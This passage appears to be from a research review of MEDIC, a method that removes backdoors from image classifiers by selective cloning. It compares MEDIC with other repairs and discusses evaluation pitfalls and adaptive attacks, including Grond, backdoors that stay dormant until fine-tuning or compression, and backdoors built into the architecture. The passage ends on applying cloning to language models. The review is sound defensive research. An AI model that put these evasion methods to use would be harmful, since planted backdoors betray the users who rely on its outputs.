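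SIG's trigger is a wave-like pattern across the whole image, and Filter's is an Instagram filter. Every rival method cut BadNets' attack success rate (ASR) to about 5% or less. Xu and colleagues comment that methods that change the model least have the advantage when an attack is this easy to remove. They attribute MEDIC's lead on the harder attacks to training a new model, which none of the rivals does.

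Over all nine models, the average attack success rate was 89.2% before repair and 8.2% after MEDIC (the paper's text gives 8.5%). The next best averages were 31.3% for ANP and 37.0% for NAD, and fine-tuning came last with 48.4%. MEDIC lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points, about the same as fine-tuning, while ANP lowered it by 4.3. The paper also lists average reductions in attack success rate, where MEDIC leads ANP by 25.7 points. Those figures match the individual results only if the calculation omits an attack that warps the image. With all nine attacks, the lead is 23.0 points.

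Nearly all of MEDIC's advantage over the best rival comes from three attacks: clean-label, SIG and one of two adaptive attacks. On these, its attack success rate was 20 to 53 points lower than the best rival's. On the other six attacks, the rate ranged from 1.6 points higher to 6.2 points lower.

This comparison puts MEDIC at a disadvantage, because the best rival differed between attacks and a defender would not know which to choose. Every rival left an ASR above 73% on at least one model, while MEDIC's highest was 17.8%. MEDIC's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 4.6 points, compared with 23.9 for Fine-Pruning on SIG. Still, at an ASR of 17.8%, more than one in six triggered images gets the attacker's label, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

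### Augmentation makes backdoors harder to remove

MEDIC's lead depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored models in their main experiment on augmented (randomly resized and cropped) images, and repeated three of the attacks without augmentation. The table compares the ASRs (%) after three of the repairs.

| Attack | Augmentation during the attack | Fine-tuning | MCR | MEDIC |
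|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | Yes | 89.2 | 90.3 | 16.8 |
| Clean-label | No | 11.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| SIG | Yes | 68.3 | 56.3 | 1.5 |
| SIG | No | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| BadNets | Yes | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| BadNets | No | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Without augmentation, all the methods worked well. MEDIC had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the six methods on the clean-label attack but the highest on SIG, where it also lost 4.0 points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.7 for fine-tuning. Averaged over the three attacks, the ASR was 3.1% for MCR and 4.6% for MEDIC, and the two had almost the same clean accuracy.

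Xu and colleagues do not explain why augmentation strengthens a backdoor. One plausible reason is that the trigger appears in many positions and sizes in the augmented training images, so the network learns a more general response that small weight changes do not break.

The harder setting, in which the poisoned models are trained with augmentation, is probably more realistic. An attacker who controls training has reason to use augmentation because it made the backdoors harder to remove and raised the models' clean accuracy from about 82–84% to 87–89%. Earlier papers that reported good results for fine-tuning or NAD may have tested them on backdoors that were easier to remove, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in MEDIC's main experiment.

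Xu and colleagues present the second experiment as a test of distribution shift, where the defender's images differ from the teacher's training images. The repairs still used augmentation, so MEDIC had to clone the teacher's responses to resized and cropped images that the teacher had not learned from. This might explain why MEDIC's ASR on SIG rose when the other methods' fell. But the backdoors were also weaker, so the experiment changed two things at once. Leaving augmentation out of both the attack and the repair would have separated the two effects. Cropping is also a mild shift compared with using photographs from a different camera.

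### More clean images and longer training

Increasing the clean set from 5% to 10% of CIFAR-10 lowered the attack success rate against MEDIC on all five attacks tested. The average fell from 7.0% to 4.0%, with the largest drop on the clean-label attack, from 16.8% to 6.9%. Clean accuracy rose slightly. Xu and colleagues did not test the other defenses with the extra images, so the experiment does not show whether MEDIC's lead grows or shrinks with more data.

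*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* showed with an image-warping attack that more data does not always help, but its student learned only from the poisoned teacher. MEDIC's clone also learns from labels, so each extra labelled image adds evidence that does not come from the teacher. The importance weights may also help limit the teacher's influence.

MEDIC trains for 60 epochs, compared with 30 for fine-tuning, 31 for Fine-Pruning, 40 for NAD, 100 for ANP and 240 for MCR. Each MEDIC epoch takes roughly twice the computation of a fine-tuning epoch, because for every batch MEDIC also runs the teacher forwards to get the activations and backwards to get the influence scores. The whole repair therefore takes about four times as much computation as fine-tuning. It still takes only minutes because it uses just 2,500 small images.

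### Choosing the settings without the trigger

A defender could choose the sharpness $\tau$ as Xu and colleagues did, by matching the clean accuracy of another repair such as fine-tuning, but it would be difficult to measure accuracy precisely enough. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A defender with 2,500 clean images might hold out 500, which would raise the standard error to 1.6 points. Because a small change in clean accuracy can accompany a large change in ASR, ordinary sampling error could lead the defender to choose a $\tau$ that leaves much more of the backdoor. Testing every clone on the same held-out images would reduce this error but not remove it.

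A method can look much better when its settings depend on information that a defender lacks. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard for backdoor attacks and defences. BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on test images. With a rule that never uses the ASR, ANP lowered a clean model's accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

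### Results in other settings

No one seems to have published an independent replication of MEDIC's experiments on image classifiers. The closest is the comparison with MIMIC on encoders, where an adapted version of MEDIC removed much of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy considerably.

Broader tests of other repairs suggest how much MEDIC's results could change in new settings. Dunnett and colleagues tested repairs in 288 scenarios, combining eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates. They tried each repair with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, drawing ten different samples of each size.

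None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's typical results, and NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning. Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat fine-tuning at removing backdoors, and both lost more clean accuracy. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model so that its loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. SAU searches for image changes that fool the original and repaired models in the same way, then trains the repaired model to resist them. Both methods date from 2023, as does MEDIC, and Xu and colleagues did not compare MEDIC with either.

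The type of attack, the dataset and the number of clean images affected the results most, and the poisoning rate mattered much less. A pruning method called BNP worked well against one attack but did worst of all the methods against another. ANP left a higher attack success rate on a MobileNet than on other networks. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that most repairs rely on patterns that their inventors saw in a few backdoored models but that do not hold for backdoors in general.

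With few clean images, the fine-tuning methods lost much more accuracy than the pruning methods did. MEDIC would probably lose even more, because it has to rebuild the whole network. Its main CIFAR-10 experiments used 2,500 images, while Dunnett and colleagues used 20 to 1,000 on that dataset.

Another gap is in testing on larger tasks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. They retested some of the defences with default settings. NAD gave one of the best results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with an ASR of about 25%, but it severely damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They accept that default settings probably made several methods look worse than they could be, but a defender who cannot measure the ASR may have little basis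 for choosing other settings.

They also ran each defence ten times against the same attack on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. MEDIC's small standard deviations are encouraging here, but they come from repeated repairs of the same backdoored models, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the attacker trained the model again.

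### What the attack success rate leaves out

Ordinary mistakes keep the ASR above zero even in a clean model. MEDIC's CIFAR-10 clones misclassify about 15% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.7% of images from other classes would get the target label even without a backdoor. The trigger may also cause more errors by obscuring part of the image. MEDIC's 1.5% on SIG is therefore as low as anyone could expect, and the difference between 3.6% and 3.2% on BadNets doesn't matter in practice.

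Since the ASR ignores other wrong labels, Dunnett and colleagues also measure recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired model labels correctly. They compare it with the clean accuracy before repair:

$$\text{recovery difference} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy before} - \text{recovery accuracy after}}{\text{clean accuracy before}}$$

Suppose a model had a clean accuracy of 90%, and after repair it labels 5% of triggered images as the attacker wants, 60% correctly, and 35% with some other wrong label. The ASR of 5% looks good, but the recovery difference is 0.33, which means accuracy on these images is a third lower than the original clean accuracy. If a car encounters a stop sign stamped with the trigger, many of the other wrong labels could be just as dangerous as the attacker's.

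Dunnett and colleagues found that recovery was poor or inconsistent for most of the repairs they tested, including FT-SAM and SAU. Xu and colleagues do not report recovery accuracy for MEDIC. Their formal goal requires only that the clone rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, so a clone could meet the goal without classifying any of those images correctly.

Overall clean accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. With $C$ classes of equal size, a loss of $\delta$ points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only

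$$\frac{\delta}{C}$$

and gains in other classes can cancel even that. In one CIFAR-100 test, the distance-based method of Wei and colleagues left an ASR of 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. The worst-affected class lost about 25 points.

The accuracy loss sometimes falls on the attacker's target class, which can make the ASR misleading, because a model that stops predicting that class also stops mistaking other inputs for it. ANP lowered the ASR of a BadNets model on CIFAR-100 to 5.73%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points, so part of the low ASR may come from the model predicting that class less often in general. However, in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target was not the worst-affected class in any run.

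They did not test MEDIC, and its published averages cannot rule out such losses. On CIFAR-10, a 20-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2 points, about as much as MEDIC lowers it on average. Weighting neurons separately for each image should help the clone keep neurons that matter to only one class, but confirming this would require accuracies for each class.

A backdoor can also survive a repair without affecting the attack success rate. Song and colleagues cite one study in which repaired models quickly regained their backdoors, and another that reactivated backdoors that repairs had only suppressed. A MEDIC clone starts from fresh weights, so it may retain less of the backdoor for an attacker to revive. To test this, researchers could train a MEDIC clone and a clean model on the same few triggered images and see whether the clone learns the backdoor faster.

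### Repairing a clean twin

Researchers usually treat the drop in a backdoored model's clean accuracy as the price of removing the backdoor. But a repair may lower the accuracy of any model. To measure this, Xu, Xu and Zhu train a twin of the backdoored model with the same settings and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They apply the same repair to both. The accuracy that the twin loses is the "tare", named after the weight of an empty container on a scale:

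$$\text{tare} = \text{accuracy of twin before repair} - \text{accuracy of twin after repair}$$

BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images. Xu, Xu and Zhu used only twins with an ASR below 5%. The table gives their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 in percentage points of clean accuracy lost, so a negative number is a gain.

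| Repair | Lost by backdoored model | Lost by twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Neural Cleanse first tries to reconstruct the trigger and repairs the model only if it finds a suspicious one. The twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under these seven methods. It lost 33.2 points under an eighth, ABL, and Xu, Xu and Zhu count this as a failure of the method.

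Fine-Pruning, SAU and I-BAU reduce the clean twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's. One reason is that the backdoored models started about two points lower, so they had less accuracy to lose. Xu, Xu and Zhu do not treat the difference between the two losses as the effect of removing the backdoor, because some of it comes from the starting accuracy and their data are not enough to determine how much.

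The tare matters most to defenders who do not know whether their model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected cost of a repair is

$$(1-p) \times \text{tare} + p \times \text{loss of the backdoored model}$$

With $p = 0.1$, these figures give an expected loss of 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.5 for I-BAU. Published tables usually show only $p = 1$.

The attacker's training schedule can make a repair appear to improve the model. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller steps, which helps the weights settle. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in step size for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the reduction never takes effect and the models are less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning finishes their training, so the published results show accuracy rising after the repair.

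Xu, Xu and Zhu confirmed this by swapping the schedules of two attacks, leaving everything else unchanged. The twins for the image-warping attack WaNet gained an average of 1.84 points from fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD with the faulty schedule, but lost 0.78 with a working one. The BadNets twins lost 0.50 points with their usual working schedule and gained 2.08 with the faulty one. The BadNets backdoor was also easier to remove with the working schedule. The three methods brought its ASR to 5% or below in all 33 runs, compared with only 15 of 33 with the faulty schedule.

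Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu, Xu and Zhu read in full based a claim of no accuracy loss on the undertrained models. TSBD, the method in one of those papers, raised the accuracy of a WaNet twin by 1.11 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points under the working one.

Fine-tuning and NAD tend to bring undertrained models to roughly the same accuracy wherever they start, so the published drop in accuracy is mostly the starting accuracy minus that common level. MEDIC's results show a similar pattern. Apart from one of the adaptive attacks, the CIFAR-10 models started with clean accuracies of 84.3 to 88.9%, and their clones all ended between 83.5 and 85.3%. The drop was smallest, 0.8 points, for the model with the lowest starting accuracy and largest, 4.7 points, for the BadNets model, which had the highest. The BadNets backdoor was among the easiest to remove, so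 its large drop is a poor measure of the difficulty of removal. Some of the pattern may come from adjusting $\tau$ to match the other methods, which ended in a similar range.

Xu, Xu and Zhu did not include MEDIC, and Xu and colleagues did not try it on a clean model. To run the test, a researcher would clone a clean twin of each backdoored model, using the same clean set and the same rule for choosing $\tau$. If the two clones lost about the same amount of accuracy, most of the loss under MEDIC would come from rebuilding a network with few images, and more clean data or a higher $\lambda$ might reduce it. If the backdoored model's clone lost much more, even after allowing for different starting accuracies, that would suggest that MEDIC fails to copy some useful behaviour when it avoids copying the backdoor.

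The cloned twin would also give a better baseline for the ASR than the 1.7% estimate, because it would include mistakes the trigger causes simply by covering or distorting the image. Using it would not change MEDIC's ranking for any one attack, since all the repairs in that comparison start from the same backdoored model.

A defender cannot train an exact twin without knowing which images the attacker poisoned. Xu, Xu and Zhu suggest instead using a separately trained clean model with the same design and training settings. For methods whose final accuracy varied little between seeds, such as fine-tuning and NAD, this substitute was off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. That would be precise enough to detect a loss of two points if MEDIC's results are equally stable between trained models.

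## Backdoors that neuron selection misses

Neuron selection can remove a backdoor only if the scores distinguish it from the real task. The backdoor and the task must use at least partly different neurons, and the backdoor must be active when the defender computes the scores. The backdoor must also be in the model's weights, because a clone keeps the teacher's architecture and any backdoor built into it. Attackers can break each of these conditions.

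Xu and colleagues tested MEDIC against three attacks designed to defeat it. Most other evidence comes from pruning and fine-tuning, which keep the attacker's weights, so it only suggests where selective cloning might fail.

### Separate and shared pathways

A trigger-specific pathway consists of neurons and connections that carry the trigger's signal and do little on clean inputs. A shared pathway serves both the real task and the backdoor. The table shows the difference for the right-turn sign with the yellow polygon.

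| | Plain right-turn sign | Right-turn sign with the polygon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | arrow → neurons A → "right turn" | polygon → neurons B → "stop sign" |
| Shared pathway | arrow → neurons A → "right turn" | arrow and polygon → neurons A → "stop sign" |

In a shared pathway, the polygon shifts the activations of neurons that also respond to ordinary signs. Each shift can be small if the polygon affects many neurons. Suppose 200 neurons each feed the stop-sign logit with a weight of 0.5, and the polygon raises each activation by 0.1. The logit rises by $200 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 10$, which is usually enough to change the answer. Deleting 20 of these neurons only reduces the rise to 9, and it removes a tenth of the neurons the network uses to recognize signs.

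Real backdoors can combine both arrangements. Even a separate pathway has to join the ordinary pathway before the output, because real stop signs and the polygon both raise the stop-sign logit.

### When MEDIC could copy a separate pathway

Backdoors that use a separate pathway are easier for MEDIC to remove, because the pathway's neurons tend to get low importance weights on clean images. The clone can still learn the pathway if those neurons respond to clean images of the target class. Suppose the attacker has connected a polygon detector to a neuron that collects evidence for stop signs. The evidence neuron is important on real stop signs, so the clone has to match its activation there. If the detector also responds slightly to the sign's octagonal outline, its signal becomes part of that activation. The clone can then learn the link from the detector to the evidence neuron, even if the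 detector itself has a low importance weight.

Clean-label attacks seem likely to increase this overlap, because they add the trigger to real images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged. One such attack was among the hardest backdoors for MEDIC to remove, but MEDIC removed almost all of another, SIG.

Clean images that contain parts of the trigger can have a similar effect, as De Muri and colleagues found with single trigger words in language models. A clean set with many yellow signs might activate the polygon detector often enough for the clone to learn what it does.

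The third risk is setting the sharpness too low. MEDIC's softmax never gives a neuron a weight of zero, so a low weight slows copying without preventing it. Suppose that for a neuron with a weight of 0.5, the clone halves its mismatch each epoch. Under plain gradient descent, with all else equal, a neuron with a weight of 0.05 takes ten epochs per halving. After 60 epochs, its mismatch is 1/64 of its starting value, so the clone has copied it almost completely. With a weight of 0.0005, the mismatch shrinks by only 4% over the same 60 epochs.

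MEDIC trains with Adam, which takes relatively large steps for parameters whose gradients are consistently small. Giving a neuron a low importance weight may therefore slow its copying less than this example suggests.

### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues designed an attack against the pruning step of their own defence, Fine-Pruning. The attacker concentrates the real task and the backdoor in the same neurons and leaves others as decoys that are inactive on clean images. Pruning deletes the decoys first. By the time it reaches the neurons that carry the backdoor, clean accuracy is falling, so the defender stops.

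This attack is one reason that Fine-Pruning includes fine-tuning. Pruning removes trigger neurons that are silent on clean images, and fine-tuning can change the shared neurons because they are active on those images. The combination works only if fine-tuning changes the shared neurons enough to break the backdoor.

### Grond: spreading the backdoor across the network

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) present Grond, an attack that withstands both pruning and fine-tuning. They start by measuring how strongly each channel reacts to a trigger. For channel $k$, with output $f_k$, the trigger-activated change (TAC) is

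$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\| f_k(x_j) - f_k(T(x_j)) \right\|_2$$

where $T(x_j)$ is the clean image $x_j$ with the trigger added. For each of ten earlier attacks, deleting the channels with the highest values removed the backdoor with little harm to clean accuracy. A defender could not normally do this, because calculating the values requires the trigger.

During training, the Grond attack repeatedly weakens the channels that a pruning defence would flag, so the backdoor spreads across the network. Its trigger is a faint pattern that resembles features of the target class. When Xu and Koffas deleted the channels most sensitive to this trigger, clean accuracy fell too, so even a defender who knew the trigger could not use this ranking to remove the backdoor without damaging the model.

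The table compares Grond with three other attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. It gives average attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent over four pruning defences and five based on fine-tuning. Narcissus is another clean-label attack whose trigger uses features of the target class.

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Clean-label | 100.0 | 38.0 | 22.6 |
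| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 |

Of the nine defences in this comparison, FT-SAM achieved the lowest ASR against Grond, at 80.1%. Spreading the backdoor was essential to the attack in at least one network, an InceptionNeXt, where FT-SAM lowered the ASR to 2.4% without the spreading step but left it at 92.0% with it.

None of the nine defences trains a new network, so these results do not show that Grond would survive MEDIC. Starting from fresh weights should make the attack harder, but the trigger's features probably also occur in clean images of the target class, so the clone could still learn them from those images.

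A test of MEDIC against Grond would also need to try the trigger on a clean network, because the attacker computes that trigger on a separate clean model to push images towards the target class.

### Pruning and clean-label backdoors

*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on spiking neural networks, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses. The inputs were in a format used by cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing them into a short burst. The attacker applies it to recordings of the target class without changing their labels.

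The researchers used only the first stage of Fine-Pruning. They ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by their firing rates on 2,000 clean recordings, deleted the least active first, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the six combinations of dataset and network. The largest average drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27 over three runs.

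Riaño and colleagues explain that the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that already serve the real task because the attacker never edits the weights directly. This explanation is incomplete, since BadNets can also work through training data alone, yet Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to its trigger. It may be more relevant that clean-label examples show the trigger together with real features of the target class, which could lead the network to combine them.

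In ordinary image networks, too, a backdoor that survives one pruning rule can still be separable from the task. In Xu and Koffas's tests, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 93.6% for the clean-label attack, while CLP, which looks for channels with unusually large weights, left 0.4%. The backdoor had distinctive channels, but average activation, the measure Fine-Pruning uses, did not identify them. Narcissus was harder to isolate, with an ASR above 96% after either method.

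### MEDIC against adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues argue that MEDIC can handle shared neurons because the clone copies only how those neurons behave on clean images. This protects the clone only if the inputs that carry the trigger's signal barely change across clean images.

The table gives the results of their three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, as ASRs in per cent.

| What the attacker does | No defence | Best other repair | MEDIC |
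|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the trigger from natural objects of different classes | 79.3 | 9.4 (MCR) | 7.1 |
| Optimises the trigger to activate important neurons | 98.5 | 24.4 (ANP) | 4.3 |
| Trains the model to keep triggered and clean activations close | 97.3 | 68.9 (ANP) | 2.7 |

MEDIC lowered clean accuracy by 3.3, 1.7 and 2.2 points on the first, second and third attacks. The third attack is the most direct test of shared pathways because it reduces the distance between triggered and clean activations in every layer. The other repairs left most of that backdoor in place, so MEDIC's result is good evidence that cloning can remove some backdoors that pruning and fine-tuning cannot.

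The first attack tests whether MEDIC still works when the clean data contains parts of the trigger. The attack fails, and Xu and colleagues think this is because the objects in the trigger are not important for recognising the target class, so the clone does not copy their effect on that class. But MCR, which blends the weights of two models, did almost as well as MEDIC without selecting any neurons.

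An attack aimed at the whole of MEDIC would need to give the backdoor's neurons high activation and influence scores on clean images. It would also have to make the backdoor survive training from random weights. None of the three attacks does all of this:

- The natural-object attack changes what the trigger contains, without directly targeting the scores or the training procedure.
- The optimised trigger targets the importance weights, which combine both scores. But it changes the triggered images, whereas the clone learns from clean ones.
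- The attack on activation distances hides differences between clean and triggered images. It does not directly control the influence score or check what a clone would learn.

For the second attack, Xu and colleagues write that they optimise the trigger to maximise the cloning loss, which measures how much the clone differs from the teacher. Taken literally, this would favour triggers that make the two models respond differently, but an attacker wants the clone to respond as the teacher does. They also write that the trigger strongly activates important neurons, so they may have maximised those activations instead.

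A stronger evaluation would have the attacker include cloning in training, then test whether the resulting backdoor passes to new clones. Wang and Zhao's transferable backdoors suggest that such an attack is possible. These backdoors subtly change the teacher's responses to clean images, and they passed to students that matched the teacher's internal features, but those students did not use MEDIC's importance weights.

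### Masks that allow for shared channels

Some pruning methods also try to account for shared neurons. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn a mask and its inverse for the same network. The mask should remove the backdoor and preserve the real task, while the inverse should do the reverse. Apart from a smoothing function, the two multipliers for each channel are

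$$\text{mask} = a + s(1-a), \qquad \text{inverse} = (1-a) + s\,a$$

where $a$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1. The selection value $s$ determines whether the channel is a candidate for pruning.

| $s$ | $a$ | Network with the mask | Network with the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Keeps the channel | Drops the channel |
| 0 | 0 | Drops the channel | Keeps the channel |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Keeps the channel | Keeps the channel |

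Dunnett and colleagues describe the candidates as the channels most relevant to both the clean and backdoor tasks. Both masked networks share the other channels as a backbone. Without it, the mask and its inverse would have to split the model into two separate working networks.

The method has three stages:

1. Learn a first mask that preserves the original predictions on clean images, with an inverse that disrupts them.
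2. For each clean image, search for a change that alters the original model's answer and produces the same new answer in the network with the inverse mask. These changed images stand in for the unknown trigger.
3. Adjust the mask so that the repaired network gives the changed images their original labels, while keeping the aims of the first two stages.

Dunnett and colleagues report that this method outperforms earlier pruning methods and is competitive with the best fine-tuning methods. It is particularly good at restoring the correct labels of triggered images. It can also use the inverse network to test whether the channels it removes can support an attack, which ordinary pruning cannot do.

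A channel mask can only keep, weaken or remove a channel's whole output. If the clean task and the backdoor both need the channel, no mask setting can remove all of its triggered behaviour while keeping all of its clean behaviour. MEDIC can in principle separate the two by learning new weights for the channel, whereas the shared backbone here keeps the attacker's weights.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

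Scores can also mislead if the backdoor is dormant when the defender computes them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that does not respond to the trigger when the attacker releases it. The backdoor becomes active after a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean images.

Their main defence tests used an ImageNet encoder that the user adapts to recognise 45 types of scene in aerial photographs. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.01%. The table gives the results, in per cent, for each order of pruning and fine-tuning.

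| Steps after release | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 92.9 | 87.1 |
| Prune, then fine-tune | 92.2 | 60.5 |
| Fine-tune, then prune | 61.7 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tune, prune, then fine-tune again | 92.4 | 47.6 |

Pruning the active model removes more of the backdoor than pruning the dormant one, but it severely damages accuracy. Recovering that accuracy brings back much of the backdoor.

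Jin and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the encoder had learned the real task well during poisoning. The correlation between its accuracy on that task at that stage and the final ASR was 0.54. They think learning both tasks together places the backdoor among features the real task needs, which protects it from fine-tuning. So such a backdoor may be both dormant and shared.

The closest evidence on selective distillation comes from their test of a version of MIMIC, the encoder defence that weights each layer by its estimated information. It lowered the attack success rate to between 0.3% and 3.8%, but further fine-tuning on clean images raised the rate again, to between 6.7% and 47.5%. The lowest and highest figures have wide margins of error.

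Their version of MIMIC uses a reference encoder. Even with a clean reference, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.9% when they repaired the encoder before fine-tuning it. A fresh student that learned only from a clean encoder could not inherit a backdoor, so some influence of the poisoned encoder may have remained. Alternatively, the trigger may also work on clean encoders after fine-tuning, because the attacker chooses it to fool several fine-tuned copies of the encoder before adding any poison.

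It is unknown how MEDIC would affect a dormant backdoor. Starting the clone from fresh weights might leave the hidden structure behind, but cloning also trains the clone on clean data, which could activate the backdoor in it. Jin and colleagues list distillation among the possible activation routes that still need testing.

The attack requires the attacker to anticipate the user's task. In one test, the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers, but after a user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the share of images that the trigger switched to the target class fell from 45.2% to 0.04%. CLIP-Inspector, a specialised defence, detected all five poisoned versions of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and lowered the attack success rate to 2.15%.

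### Backdoors that compression activates

Developers often compress a network before using it, for example by deleting its least important weights (pruning) or storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). An attacker can arrange the weights so that either operation activates a backdoor. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model whose ASR rose from 0.40% to 99.99% when half of it was pruned.

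They applied several defences to the uncompressed models, then compressed the results and measured the ASR. The figures are in per cent.

| Defence before compression | ASR after 8-bit quantisation | ASR after 50% pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| I-BAU | 10.2 | 76.2 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 1.1 | 27.3 |
| MNP | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 0.5 | 1.5 |

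MNP, which ranks neurons by the size of their weights, removed most of both backdoors. A dormant backdoor can therefore still show up in some scores. It can also break when a repair changes the weights for another reason, which may explain why Neural Attention Distillation did well under quantisation.

Logit-Margin Repulsion is the defence that Yang and colleagues propose. It first trains the model to get clean images wrong. The class that then receives the highest average log-probability is the suspected target, $c$. The defence next trains the original model with a penalty on clean images from all other classes:

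$$\max\left(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + 3\right)$$

The penalty disappears once the suspected class's logit $z_c$ is at least 3 below the highest other logit. A trigger, or a shift caused by compression, then has a larger gap to overcome. Finally, the method deletes the inputs to the last layer whose weights for class $c$ changed most and fine-tunes the model.

Yang and colleagues did not test MEDIC. Quantisation attacks depend on how individual weights round, so a clone with different weights would probably disrupt them. Pruning attacks may be harder to disrupt if the clone reproduces the relative importance of the teacher's channels. A defender would need to check the clone both before and after compression.

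### Backdoors that return after repair

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* tests models repaired with ANP, SAU and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs possible triggers. Attack success rates (ASRs) were low after repair, but in most cases they rose above 80% when the models were trained for a few more epochs on data that included a small number of poisoned images. ASRs stayed mostly low in clean models given the same training.

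The comparison with clean models matters because any network can learn a new backdoor from enough poisoned examples. The repaired models learned it much more easily than clean models did, so they had probably kept some of the old backdoor.

The paper also cites an attack that needs no access to training. The attacker sends inputs to the repaired model, observes its answers and computes a separate change for each image to restore the backdoor's behaviour. This attack is weaker evidence by itself, because small changes computed for individual images can fool clean models too.

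All three repairs start from the attacker's weights. A MEDIC clone does not start from those weights, but matching the teacher's activations could reintroduce part of the backdoor. MIMIC's rebound is a reason to test this, since its student also learns from a teacher's internal signals.

### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker who supplies the code for a network can put a backdoor in its design. For example, the network could contain a fixed operation that detects a certain pattern and sends a signal directly to the output for the target class. The operation has no learned weights, so neither fine-tuning nor retraining from scratch would remove it.

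MEDIC would copy such a backdoor before training began, because the clone has the teacher's architecture. Importance weights would not help, since they affect only which activations the clone learns to match. Training on clean images would not teach the clone to counteract an operation that those images don't trigger.

The result would be less predictable if the signal passed through trainable layers before reaching the output, because the clone's new weights would determine which class the signal makes more likely. The trigger might still cause mistakes, but not necessarily the one the attacker wanted.

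A defender using a standard design can avoid this problem by loading the suspect weights into a trusted implementation and cloning that. For a custom design, the defender would have to inspect the code or distil the model into a different architecture, which gives up neuron-by-neuron matching. Cloning still works with small changes to the architecture. Xu and colleagues removed the dropout layers from a VGG network, and a defender could also leave out an unexplained operation if the remaining neurons could still be matched.

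## What carries over to language models

Cloning a large language model with MEDIC would require the original model's architecture and access to its activations, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. The defender would also have to train the clone from scratch, on clean text broad enough to score the neurons behind every ability worth keeping. Training from scratch and finding such text are both much harder for a large language model than for a ten-class image classifier.

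### The cost of fresh weights and broad text

MEDIC rebuilds a CIFAR-10 classifier from 2,500 images in about 15 minutes. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Cloning a language model should need less text than training it did, because each token supplies thousands of activations to match, but nobody has measured how much less.

The closest estimate of the computation required comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in a language model with only 100 million weights, damaged a copy of that model by adding noise to its weights, and distilled the suppressed model into the copy. Making the copy resist relearning as well as a model that had never learned the ability took 60–80% of the computation of full retraining. For a model with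 billions of weights, a similar share would be far more computation than most people who download one have available.

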